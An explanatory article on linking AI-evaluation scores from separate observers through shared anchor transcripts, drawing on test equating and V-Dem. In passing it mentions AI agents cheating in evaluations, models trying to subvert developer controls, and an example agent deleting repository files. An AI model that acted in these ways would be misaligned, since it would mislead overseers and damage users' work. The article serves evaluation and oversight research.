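# Common anchor transcripts for linking AI evaluations by separate observers

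## Why scores from separate observers cannot be compared directly

Common anchor transcripts are records of AI sessions that several evaluators all score, in addition to the material each scores alone, so that their scores can be put on one scale. Test designers have used a similar method since the 1940s. When two groups of students sit different exams, including some of the same questions in both lets examiners work out how much of the difference in marks comes from the students and how much from the exams. Anchor transcripts are needed in AI evaluation when each evaluator sees an AI system in only one setting, say one team in customer service and another in software development, and somebody wants to know where the system behaves worse.

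An *observer* is the person, team or judge model that assigns the scores. A judge model is a language model that grades the output of AI systems, and its prompt and rubric count as part of the observer. A *transcript* is the record of an AI system's messages, actions and results in one session. A *setting* is the deployment context whose transcripts an observer normally scores. An *anchor transcript*, or anchor, is one that every observer scores in addition to transcripts from its own setting. *Severity* is how much more harshly an observer scores a set of transcripts than a stated reference does.

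The reference can be another observer, a panel or an average, and the choice is partly a matter of convenience. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges on 977 Brazilian student essays, uses pooled human scores to set the zero point of the scale. A different zero point would shift every judge's severity by the same amount, so it would not change the differences between judges. It would change only comparisons with the reference, such as "this judge is harsher than the human standard".

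Oversight of AI companies now involves separate observers of this kind. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models from inside the company, each within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other two: the evaluator METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale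 complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow. If all four assessors scored how concerning the conduct they saw was, each score would come from different material and a different judge. Anchors could help, but only on a question that all four had agreed to score.

### Conduct and severity in a single average

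Suppose observers score each transcript from 0 to 10 for concerning conduct, with 10 the most concerning. An observer's average over the transcripts of one setting then has three parts:

average score = conduct in the setting + severity of the observer + noise

Conduct in the setting is the average score the reference would give all the transcripts from that setting, so it includes whatever the users and tasks there bring out in the system. Severity is the typical difference between the observer's scores and the reference's. Noise includes chance variation in which transcripts were sampled and the observer's inconsistency from one transcript to the next.

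Observer A scores 200 customer-service transcripts and averages 4.0. Observer B scores 200 coding transcripts and averages 5.5. Higher scores mean worse conduct. A is the reference, so its severity is zero, and this example ignores noise. If B is exactly as severe as A, the system's conduct is 1.5 points worse in coding. If B scores 1.5 points more harshly, conduct is the same in both settings. If B scores 2.5 points more harshly, conduct is one point better in coding, despite the higher average. An analyst can add any amount to B's severity, subtract the same amount from the estimate of conduct in coding, and still get the same two averages.

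Collecting more transcripts does not solve this problem. With 20,000 transcripts per observer instead of 200, the noise in each sum would typically shrink to a tenth of its size, but the analyst still could not tell how much of the sum came from the AI system and how much from the observer. The larger sample could also mislead readers, who may take narrow error bars around the gap of 1.5 as evidence about the system alone, when they describe the combined effect of the system and the people or models who scored it.

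In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, a tutorial for the rating-analysis program Facets, Linacre (2012) gives an example in which New York raters score New York students and California raters score California students. The California average is 3.7, the New York average is 3.5, and the newspapers report that California's students perform better. California's students may perform better, its raters may be more lenient, or both may be true, and the ratings are consistent with all three explanations. Linacre's suggested remedies all create some overlap, for instance by flying a few raters to the other state or by having California raters score some of the New York students.

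An analyst who discovers the problem after scoring has finished can usually only assume that something is equal. In Linacre's example, the analyst can assume either that the two sets of raters are equally severe on average or that the two sets of students are equally able, and the statistical model fits the ratings exactly as well either way. For observers A and B, assuming equal severity would put the gap in conduct at 1.5 and assuming equal conduct would put it at zero, and the scores give no reason to prefer either assumption.

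A common rubric does not make the scores comparable either. In one of Linacre's practice data sets, two judges rate three examinees and two other judges rate four different examinees, all on the same five criteria. The Facets program warns that the data may fall into two disjoint subsets, because the two pairs of judges have no examinees in common. It still prints severity estimates for all four judges, which Linacre calls "somewhat accidental". Two AI evaluation teams that share a rubric and a training course are in much the same position. The training may well have brought their severities closer together, but without some overlap they cannot tell whether it did.

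Language models differ in how severely they rate. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine models on a scale first fitted to human ratings of hateful comments. All nine flagged content more readily than the median human rater, and models from the same provider could differ widely. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models on the same coding-agent transcripts and also found some systematically harsher than others.

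*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 roughly fortnightly batches, using a checklist with nine parts such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Higher scores are better, so a stricter reviewer gives lower scores. One reviewer worked on every batch, alone until 21 May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch from then on. A third scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's.

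With the new reviewer's scores included, the firm's raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Once Zhang and Esposito had adjusted for the reviewers' severity, the rise was 0.102 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted level rose by 0.48 standard deviations while the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures do not add up exactly because of rounding). A manager with only the raw figures would have concluded that the agent was not improving. As a check, Zhang and Esposito looked at the original reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and found a rise of 0.124 a month.

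The difference in severity varied by criterion, however. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the original reviewer on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure. The new reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings compared with the original reviewer's 5.0%. An evaluation with several criteria therefore needs to compare severity separately for each one.

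The adjustment was possible because both reviewers had worked on the same batches. As Zhang and Esposito put it, "a program whose raters do not overlap cannot separate its raters from its agent". But their reviewers split each batch between them instead of scoring the same recordings, so the adjustment assumes that neither received the harder half. That assumption is reasonable for interviews from one product in one fortnight, but quite unreasonable for A and B, because their customer-service and coding transcripts are not a random split of one batch.

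### How anchors separate the two

Anchors create the overlap directly. Suppose that A and B also score the same 25 anchor transcripts, and that A averages 4.2 on them and B 5.2. Both have read the same material, so the conduct in the anchors adds the same amount to each average and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other:

5.2 − 4.2 = severity of B − severity of A = 1.0

This average difference between two observers' scores on the same anchors is their *offset*. The analyst takes it off the raw gap:

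(5.5 − 4.0) − 1.0 = 0.5

Coding scores 4.5 and customer service 4.0 on A's scale, or 5.5 and 5.0 on B's. The gap is 0.5 on either scale, so B's strictness accounts for two thirds of the original difference. With only 25 anchors, the offset has an appreciable margin of error, which carries over to the adjusted gap.

The adjustment was made without anyone deciding what score the anchors deserved. This is useful in practice, since experts may disagree for a long time about the correct score for a transcript. However, the adjustment only puts A and B on one scale and does not establish which of them is right about the AI system. Zhang and Esposito make the same qualification about their two reviewers.

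Without anchors, there are two averages and three unknowns, which are the conduct in each setting and B's severity relative to A. The anchors add two averages but only one unknown, the level of conduct in the anchors, so there are four of each. The two counts are equal for any number of observers. For example, ten observers in ten settings produce 20 averages, and the unknowns are ten levels of conduct, nine relative severities and one anchor level. Because the averages never outnumber the unknowns, the averages alone cannot provide a check on the answer.

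The general condition for comparing scores is *connectivity*, which means that a chain of jointly scored transcripts joins any two observers. If A and B share some transcripts, and B shares others with a third observer, C, then the offset between A and C is the sum of the offsets between A and B and between B and C. The errors roughly add up too. An observer who shares transcripts with nobody stays on a separate scale, however careful the scoring. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, shows the difficulty with four people and four test questions. Two people answer questions 1 and 2, the other two answer questions 3 and 4, and each person gets one right. The four people can be judged equally able only by assuming that the two pairs of questions are equally hard. The simplest way to meet the connectivity condition is for every observer to score the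 same set of anchors, which links each observer directly to every other, though other patterns of overlap can also meet it.

Connectivity can fail without anyone noticing. In an oral examination Linacre describes, pairs of raters were supposed to change partners at every break, but nobody supervised the changes. The examination board learned only from the later data analysis that the raters had kept their first partners throughout. It had to assume, without being able to check, that all the pairs were equally severe. Linacre advises running the analysis while scores are still coming in, when a missing link is easy to repair. For anchors, this means checking early that each observer has scored them.

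### The design in educational testing

Test designers call this arrangement the *common-item nonequivalent-groups* design, or nonequivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT). Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces it to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which first used an anchor in 1941. One group of people takes test form X, a group from a different population takes form Y, and both groups answer the anchor items. The groups may differ in ability, which Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, describes as a confounding factor when comparing the difficulty of the forms. Performance on the anchor items gives an estimate of the difference in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores is due to the forms. According to *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026), the design is still one of the two common approaches in large-scale assessment, along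 with one that assumes the groups have equal ability.

The match with AI evaluation is exact in its arithmetic, provided that each part goes in the right place.

| In test equating | In AI evaluation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Group of test-takers | Observer | A and B |
| Item | Transcript | One session |
| Test form | The transcripts of one setting | 200 customer-service, 200 coding |
| Anchor items | Anchor transcripts | 25, scored by both |
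| Ability of the group | Severity of the observer | B higher by 1.0 |
| Easiness of the form | Conduct in the setting | Coding higher by 0.5 |

A severe observer gives higher scores on every transcript, just as an able group scores higher on every test item. A setting full of bad conduct raises any observer's scores for concern, just as an easy test form raises anybody's marks. However, a testing programme estimates the difficulty of its forms so that it can correct test-takers' scores, whereas the evaluator of an AI system wants to know the conduct in each setting and can stop once they have estimated it.

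Two recent papers use anchors to link tests of AI systems, which take the place of the test-taker, rather than to link observers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) selects anchor prompts that work alike across ten languages, so that a model's safety can be compared between languages. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a reusable set of anchor prompts that sets a difficulty scale, on which its method can later place new prompts. As of December 2026, no AI evaluation programme appears to have published results from separate observers scoring the same anchor transcripts, although the joint tests run by national AI institutes are a possible exception. For now, evidence on how well the method works has to come largely from education and other fields.

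The comparison with testing is imperfect partly because a group in testing usually consists of hundreds or thousands of people, whose individual quirks largely average out, while a group of observers may be a single person or judge model. Running the same judge model over the anchors ten times reduces its inconsistency but does not add members to the group. The analyst must therefore rely on the number of anchors for precision.

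The forms are also less alike than in testing. *Equating*, in Moses's strict sense, adjusts forms that the test developer built to the same specifications and administered under the same conditions, with the aim of making scores interchangeable for any purpose. Customer-service and coding sessions have no common specification. Albano uses *linking* when scales are similar but not interchangeable, which better describes what anchors do here. An average of 4.5 for coding on A's scale estimates the average score A would have given those 200 transcripts. It is a much weaker guide to the score A would have given any one of them.

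### What the adjustment assumes

Adjusting the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the anchors mean the same thing to all observers. Each observer has to see the same content and answer the same question about it, and no anchor may seem unusually bad to one observer for reasons unrelated to that observer's general strictness. Suppose B is only 0.5 points harsher than A on 20 of the 25 anchors. The other five show an AI agent deleting files from a code repository, and B, who knows software, scores them 3.0 points higher than A does. The average offset is still 1.0, but using the 0.5 offset from the 20 ordinary anchors would make the adjusted gap between the settings 1.0 instead of 0.5.

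The other assumption, *transfer*, is that an observer's severity on the anchors also holds for transcripts from the observer's own setting. A never scored the coding transcripts, so the adjustment depends on an assumption about how A would have scored them. Testing data have the same limitation, and Moses notes that the design requires assumptions about how each group would have performed on the form it did not take. B could be 1.0 points harsher than A on the anchors but 1.5 points harsher on coding transcripts, in which case the true gap in conduct is zero. With the same anchor scores, B could instead be only 0.3 points harsher on coding transcripts, in which case the true gap is 1.2 points.

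A difference between observers measured on anchor transcripts may not transfer to their own transcripts. In Zhang and Esposito, the newcomer was the stricter of the two main reviewers in all nine batches they shared, but the difference ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would easily produce. The checklist provides stronger evidence, since the two disagreed most on judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video had frozen. Anchors made up mostly of clear-cut events could therefore understate the difference between observers whose own transcripts are full of borderline cases. Moses similarly notes that the quality of a link between test forms depends on how well the anchor represents both forms. Testing for transfer requires additional scores, such as A's scores on a sample of B's coding transcripts.

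## Choosing how to link the observers

Scoring a common set of anchors is one of several ways to create overlap between observers. These methods differ in how many extra scores they need, how precisely they measure severity, and what the analyst has to assume. The grids below show each design for four observers, A to D, who normally score customer service, coding, web research and sales. Each setting has four transcripts. An x marks a transcript the observer scores, and a dot marks one the observer does not.

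### A common set

```
     service   coding    research  sales     anchors
A    x x x x   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   x x
B    . . . .   x x x x   . . . .   . . . .   x x
C    . . . .   . . . .   x x x x   . . . .   x x
D    . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   x x x x   x x
```

All four observers score the same two anchors, which adds eight scores. In a more realistic case, ten observers would each score 200 transcripts from one setting and the same 25 anchors, which would add 250 scores in total. If the difference between any two observers' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across transcripts, the offset estimated from 25 anchors has a standard error of 1.5/√25 = 0.30 points.

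### Exchanges between pairs

```
     service   coding    research  sales
A    x x x x   x . . .   . . . .   . . . .
B    x . . .   x x x x   x . . .   . . . .
C    . . . .   . x . .   x x x x   x . . .
D    . . . .   . . . .   . x . .   x x x x
```

Here neighbouring observers score some of each other's transcripts. This exchange adds only one score per shared transcript, because one of the two observers would have scored it anyway. But A and D share no transcripts, so the analyst can compare them only through B and C.

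Each step in such a chain adds error. With a common set, adding the offset between A and B to the offset between B and C gives exactly the offset between A and C:

(A − B) + (B − C) = A − C

B's scores cancel because both offsets use the same transcripts. In a chain, B shares one batch with A and another with C, so if B happens to be harsh on the first and lenient on the second, that chance variation does not cancel.

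If the errors at each step are independent, the squares of their standard errors add. Suppose the ten observers form a chain in which each pair of neighbours shares 25 transcripts. The standard error is 0.30 for neighbours, 0.42 for observers two steps apart and 0.90 for the two ends of the chain, which are nine steps apart. The chain needs 225 extra scores, nearly as many as the common set, but its largest standard error is three times that of the common set. To reduce that error to 0.30, each pair of neighbours would have to share 225 transcripts.

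Other patterns of exchange give smaller errors. If the first and last observers also exchange 25 transcripts, the chain becomes a ring, and the largest error falls to 0.47. If all ten observers exchange with one another, sharing five or six transcripts per pair, the error is about 0.28 for every pair, for the same total effort as the common set. These figures assume that the analyst estimates all the severities together, so that indirect links add to the direct ones. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, 2015) provides a method for irregular patterns like these, intended for uses such as grant panels and research assessment. The method treats assessors and what they assess as a network, gives more weight to scores in which the assessor declared more confidence, and infers the assessors' relative standards if the network is well enough connected.

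The advantages of a common set over a thorough exchange are therefore mostly practical rather than statistical. Ten observers who all exchange transcripts with one another need 45 arrangements, each of which may raise questions of confidentiality. A new observer can join a common set by scoring the 25 anchors, without further work from the others. A common set also makes it easier to identify who gave an unusual score. If two observers differ by four points on an exchanged transcript, the analyst cannot tell whose score is unusual, but on an anchor the analyst can compare both scores with those of the other eight observers. Some checks are still possible with an exchange. *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* found that analysts could detect unusual rating behaviour under all three incomplete designs it examined, although the sensitivity of the indicators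 varied with the design.

The main advantage of exchange is that it uses the transcripts the evaluator wants to know about. A scores some of B's coding transcripts, so exchange can also test transfer. The advantage weakens along a chain, because A sees none of C's or D's transcripts.

*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compares ways of assigning raters to examinees, using a statistical model that estimates raters' severity and examinees' ability together. When only a subset of examinees had two or more raters, the standard errors were smallest if all raters scored the same linking set. Having two raters score every examinee was even more precise, but for ten observers with 200 transcripts each, that would take 2,000 extra scores, compared with 250 for a common linking set. DeMars and colleagues recommend the common set when most examinees can have only one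 rating, which is usually the case in AI evaluation.

Their other comparison is harder to reconcile with the calculations for chains above, which favour many partners. With two raters for every examinee, standard errors were higher when raters shared one examinee with each of many partners than when they shared many examinees with just two. One possible explanation is that the standard error for one rater may be calculated as if the other raters' severities were known, which would leave out the error that builds up along a chain. The differences were small, especially for the examinees.

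### A few observers who score in several settings

```
     service   coding    research  sales
A    x x x x   x x . .   x x . .   x x . .
B    . . . .   x x x x   . . . .   . . . .
C    . . . .   . . . .   x x x x   . . . .
D    . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   x x x x
```

In this design, observer A links all the others, who do no extra work. With ten observers, A scores 25 transcripts from each of the other nine settings, or 225 in all, which more than doubles A's workload. The standard error of a comparison is 0.30 between A and any other observer. It rises to 0.42 between two of the others, because they are compared through A.

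This design does not assume that B's severity transfers from one kind of transcript to another, because A and B both score B's own material. But it relies heavily on A. If A is harsher on coding than on sales, coding will look worse than it is, and no one will be able to detect the mistake from the scores. A second bridge observer would provide a check. A judge model can serve as a bridge observer cheaply if it is allowed to read all the transcripts, but its severity may also vary between settings.

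### Random assignment

Randomly assigning observers to settings prevents favouritism, but it does not make the observers equally severe. If severity varies between observers with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the difference between two randomly chosen observers has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, nearly as large as the 1.5-point gap between customer service and coding in the earlier example. With five randomly chosen observers in each setting, the difference in average severity between the settings has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. Random assignment evens out average severity only when there are many observers, and most AI evaluations have few.

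It works much better when the evaluator deals out individual transcripts:

```
     service   coding    research  sales
A    x . . .   . x . .   . . x .   . . . x
B    . x . .   . . x .   . . . x   x . . .
C    . . x .   . . . x   x . . .   . x . .
D    . . . x   x . . .   . x . .   . . x .
```

Each setting now has the same mix of observers, so a harsh observer raises the average of every setting by the same amount. The settings can be compared without adjustment, and the design needs no extra scores because each transcript is scored only once. However, every observer must be able to read and judge transcripts from every setting, which may not be possible for an outside assessor whose agreement covers only one part of a company's work.

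Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a help page for the Facets program, describes a similar plan for essays. In the complete version, 12 judges each score three essays by each of 32 examinees, for a total of 1,152 ratings. A reduced plan keeps everything connected with 180 ratings. The minimal plan uses only 96, one per essay, with a different judge for each of an examinee's three essays. This links the judges because the model assumes that an examinee has the same ability in all three essays. With a twelfth of the ratings, errors would typically be about three and a half times as large as in the complete version.

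### No overlap

```
     service   coding    research  sales
A    x x x x   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
B    . . . .   x x x x   . . . .   . . . .
C    . . . .   . . . .   x x x x   . . . .
D    . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   x x x x
```

Without overlap, the analyst has to replace the missing link with an assumption. *Group anchoring*, which involves no anchor transcripts despite its name, sets the averages of several groups to the same value while letting the members of each group differ. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* recommends it where examinees were assigned to tasks more or less at random, so that the groups should have about the same average ability. It also suggests trying more than one assumption and comparing the results.

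If an evaluation is meant to find out where an AI system behaves worse, assuming that it behaves equally well in all four settings presupposes the answer. The assumption makes more sense for other questions, such as which of several AI systems behaves worst overall when each setting contains a random selection of them.

*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026), published in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, tested the method with simulations and with 13 raters' ratings of 75 musical performances by high-school students. For the students, estimates from group anchoring generally correlated with those from a fully connected design about as highly as estimates from partly connected designs did, especially in larger samples. Estimates for the raters were less stable, and according to the paper, group anchoring may not be appropriate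 for evaluating rater severity.

The favourable result for students provides only limited support, because a correlation can remain high even if every score in one group is half a point too high. When observers work in separate settings, an error of that kind could reverse the conclusion.

### The Varieties of Democracy project

The fullest working example is a political science project, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg. It asks experts to rate features of political systems, such as freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have contributed and that the project aims for at least five per country on each question. Most experts rate only one country. An expert corresponds to an observer, a country to a setting, and one year in that country to a transcript.

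Experts on the same country have usually rated more than a century of the same years, so their severity is easy to compare. Comparing experts on different countries is much harder, and V-Dem has tried three kinds of link between them.

*Bridge coders* rate a second country over a long period, usually from 1900 or 2005 to the present. Coppedge and colleagues count between 600 and 700 of them. At first the project encouraged experts to pick countries with very different histories. V-Dem explained in a 2018 policy brief that an expert who rates two such countries is more likely to use the whole scale, which shows more clearly where the expert draws the lines between categories. Now that it has more data, the project steers experts towards countries with few bridge coders, where another link helps most.

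*Lateral coders* rate several other countries at a single date, usually 1 January 2012. About 350 experts have done so, covering 5.5 countries on average. This links each of them to many other experts for relatively little work, but it also distorted some of the results. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that lateral coders sometimes saw a country very differently from the experts who had rated it over many years. If five regular experts give a country 3 every year and three lateral coders give it 2 for 2012 only, a simple average falls to 2.6 in 2012 and returns to 3 in 2013, although nobody thought the country had changed. V-Dem's model adjusts for severity, but similar jumps still appeared. Most were well within the margins of error, but they made graphs of trends misleading.

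The project now copies each country-year that lateral coders rated. The copy contains everyone's ratings and helps the model estimate the experts' severity. The model directly uses only ratings from experts who rated the country over several years for that country's published score. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this method counts the regular experts' ratings twice and that the published score loses information from additional raters that should in principle make it more accurate.

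AI evaluators could run into the same problem. Suppose A scores some coding transcripts from March to create a link. If the analyst averages those scores with B's, coding may appear to improve or worsen only in March. The analyst can avoid this by using A's scores only to estimate severity.

The third kind of link is a common set of items, such as *anchoring vignettes*. These are short descriptions of imaginary countries, without names or dates, that contain all the information needed to answer a question. Any expert can rate them, including the many who do not feel able to judge a second real country. In the first round, in 2015–16, V-Dem presented 116 vignettes to 599 experts from 94 countries, and it later extended them to nearly all its expert questions. Rating vignettes is optional for most experts, but the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%. Those who take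 part usually see vignettes for a random fifth of the questions in their surveys.

V-Dem reviews the vignettes after each round. Its writers design each one to fall near the boundary between two categories, so even experts who differ in strictness should largely agree on their order. When experts rank the vignettes for a question inconsistently, their ratings provide little information about how strict each expert is, and the team writes new ones. In 2018 it replaced the 20% or so of vignettes that had worked worst.

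#### What the model does where links are sparse

V-Dem's statistical model combines the ratings with *priors*, which are starting assumptions that the data can override. One prior places each expert's standards near the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average near the world average. The model can therefore use the ratings of an expert who has rated two countries to help estimate the standards of a colleague who has rated only one. For most questions the links reach nearly every country, but one to three countries have no links.

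Another prior sets where each country's score starts, conventionally in the middle of the scale. Pemstein and colleagues found that this pulled poorly linked countries towards the middle, even when their experts gave them perfect ratings. For example, the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013–14, the only period in which all the experts agreed that the country was free of them. The model now starts from the country's average raw rating, weighted by the experts' confidence and put on a standard scale. This gives more plausible results, but it in effect assumes that experts are equally severe unless the links show otherwise. Where links are sparse, the model cannot detect or correct a difference in severity.

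V-Dem's data give reasons to doubt that assumption. Coppedge and colleagues tested the experts' personal characteristics and found only one that was consistently associated with ratings. Experts rated their own country more harshly than experts from elsewhere did. Experts on the period before 1900 also rate about 20 later years, typically 1900 to 1920, and many give higher scores than modern experts do for the same years. Pemstein and colleagues think this is probably because most countries were less democratic before 1900, so these experts have lower standards. When V-Dem calculates the starting value, it adds the average difference to the historical experts' ratings, the same kind of correction as the offset between A and B. An observer who spends months on a setting full of bad conduct might similarly become lenient.

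V-Dem has had some success in bringing experts' standards closer together before scoring. Experts who joined later used to rate only the years from 2005, and the project suspected that they judged those years only against recent decades. It now also asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. In the years both groups rated, these experts have tended to agree with the original experts more closely than earlier newcomers did. AI evaluators could likewise show new observers a wide range of transcripts first, though they would still need to measure the remaining difference in standards.

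Even with all these links, Coppedge and colleagues say that bridge coding has not fully solved the problem of comparing countries. V-Dem's task is unusually difficult because it covers 182 countries and few people know several of them well. Ten AI observers who all scored the same 25 anchors would be much more densely linked, but the anchors might represent the observers' settings less well than a bridge coder's second country represents real politics.

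### Which design to use

The table compares the designs for ten observers, on the same assumptions as before.

| Design | Extra scores | Standard error of the offset between two observers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common set of 25 | 250 | 0.30 | Severity on the anchors holds in each observer's setting |
| Chain of exchanges | 225 | 0.30 to 0.90 | Severity holds from one link to the next |
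| Exchanges between all pairs | 250 | 0.28 | Each observer is equally severe across settings |
| One bridge observer | 225, all by one observer | 0.30 or 0.42 | The bridge observer is equally severe in every setting |
| Transcripts dealt at random | 0 | No offset needed | Every observer can judge every setting, with the same severity |
| No overlap | 0 | Cannot be estimated | Observers, or settings, are equal on average |

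If all observers can read and judge every setting, the evaluator should assign the transcripts to them at random. This will often be possible with judge models, where the main obstacle is getting permission to share the transcripts.

If observers have to stay in their own settings, a common set is usually the best choice for groups of five or more. It is also the best choice for smaller groups if new observers will join later or confidentiality prevents exchanges. Evaluators can remove sensitive details from 25 anchors much more easily than from a steady flow of exchanged transcripts.

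Exchange is better than a common anchor set for two to four observers who can read one another's material, especially if their settings differ so much that no anchor set could represent them all. With four observers in a ring and 25 shared transcripts per link, the standard error is at most 0.30 for every pair, so exchange is as precise as a common set that takes the same amount of work. Larger groups need either longer chains or many more exchange arrangements.

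Evaluators should combine the two designs when an important decision depends on comparing very different settings. The common set then provides the main link, and a smaller exchange tests whether observers are as severe elsewhere as they are on the anchors. Ten exchanged transcripts from one setting would give an offset with a standard error of 0.47, so only a change in severity of about a point or more would be detectable. With any design, evaluators can follow Winsteps' advice to fill the planned grid with made-up scores and run the analysis before anyone starts work, to check whether any observer is disconnected from the rest.

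If no link is possible, the evaluator should report each setting on its own observer's scale and not rank the settings. Group anchoring can show how much a ranking depends on the assumption behind it, but it cannot replace the missing scores.

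## Selecting the anchor transcripts and having them scored

An offset depends on which transcripts the observers share. If every anchor shows an AI system behaving well, a strict observer and a lenient one will both give scores near zero, and they will look equally severe. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing anchors in the following order:

1. List the settings and the types of conduct the rubric covers.
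2. Draw candidates from each setting, about three times as many as the final set needs.
3. Ask people who are not observers to score the candidates in a pilot.
4. Keep a set that covers a spread of levels, including borderline cases.
5. Hold some of the other candidates in reserve, to replace anchors that leak or stop working.

A random sample of candidates shows what ordinary sessions look like, but it will usually miss rare conduct. If one session in 100 contains serious misconduct, a random sample of 40 has a two-in-three chance of containing none, so evaluators also have to search for it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used AI tools to find cases of cheating in its own evaluations. It developed a method for building such tools with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and others. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises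 the method, which includes repeated checks on the tool's accuracy. The search tool should not be one of the observers. If judge model B picks the candidates, the pool will leave out misconduct that B tends to overlook, and scores on the anchors will not reveal that weakness.

Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005), in *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, advise test designers to find out in a pilot whether scorers agree and whether they use the rating scale as intended. For anchors, the reason for a disagreement matters more than its size. If pilot scorers differ because the transcript does not show whether the user gave permission for an action, the evaluator should repair or drop it. But if they agree on what happened and differ over how bad it was, the transcript makes a good anchor, because strict and lenient observers are most likely to disagree on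 such borderline cases. Dropping every transcript that divided the pilot scorers would leave only clear-cut events, on which Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers hardly differed.

The pilot is also the time to improve the rubric, because a later change could alter every observer's severity, and they would have to score the anchors again. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two supporting details, and was revised to require a particular concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30%.

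A and B should not take part in the pilot. They might recognise the anchors later, and an evaluator who kept the transcripts on which A and B had agreed would push the offset towards zero.

### Representing content and difficulty

Anchors should resemble the observers' ordinary transcripts in the tasks and types of conduct they contain, and in the proportions of each. In the earlier example, five anchors with deleted files, on which B was 3.0 points harsher than A, raised the offset from 0.5 to 1.0. If such deletions occur in only 2% of coding sessions, B is on average 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 3.0 = 0.55 points harsher than A in coding, and the anchors overstate the difference by 0.45 points.

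Anchors should also resemble ordinary transcripts in how bad the conduct is, which corresponds to the difficulty of test items. Test designers agree that an anchor set should have about the same average difficulty as the full test, but they have argued for 20 years about whether it also needs the same spread from easy to hard. A set with the same average and spread is called a *minitest*. A *miditest* has the same average but consists mostly of items of medium difficulty.

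The traditional advice was to use a minitest. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test*, found that anchors with a smaller spread consistently correlated more highly with the full test, which many designers take as a sign of a better link. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* derived the same result mathematically from several standard models of how people answer test items. Laukaityte and Wiberg (2024), in *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features*, report that later studies of SAT data supported the miditest, that Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith found in 2016 that it does not generally give the highest correlation, and that Sinharay replied in 2018 that some of the situations they had considered were unrealistic and that both designs could be useful. Fitzpatrick and Skorupski (2016), in *Equating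 With Miditests Using IRT*, found in simulations that minitests and miditests performed about equally well under most conditions.

Laukaityte and Wiberg also ran simulations based on the Swedish college admissions test. The table shows the average size of the systematic error, in score points, for a method that links one test form to the anchor and then the anchor to the other form.

| Anchor compared with the full test | Groups of similar ability | Groups of different ability |
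|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread | 0.53 | 2.60 |
| Wider spread | 3.61 | 3.24 |
| Narrower spread | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| Easier on average | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Harder on average | 0.32 | 6.47 |

An anchor with a narrower spread of difficulty did better than an exact copy when the groups differed in ability, and worse when they were alike. A wider spread did worse in both cases. Mismatching the average difficulty made little difference in two of the four cases but caused the table's largest error in another. These results fit the usual advice, as Moses summarises it, to match the average difficulty but not necessarily the spread.

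That advice needs adjusting slightly for transcripts, because an observer's severity may change along the scale. Suppose B scores 1.0 points higher than A on any transcript with something wrong in it, but both give zero to a spotless one. If a fifth of coding sessions are spotless, B's average severity in coding is 0.8. A set of 25 anchors would give the correct offset of 0.8 if five were spotless, but 1.0 if all showed middling conduct.

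The gap between a judge model's scores and people's can also vary along the scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all 11 judges tested on two sets of essays squeezed their scores towards the middle of the scale, compared with human raters. They showed no such effect on a third set, and on a fourth, made up of long narratives, the typical judge spread its scores more widely than the human raters did. If B squeezes its scores, it will be harsher than A on mild misconduct and more lenient on serious misconduct, and anchors from the middle of the scale could show no difference. An anchor set should therefore match the average level of the settings and include some transcripts from each part of the scale that the observers regularly use.

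### How bad the conduct should be

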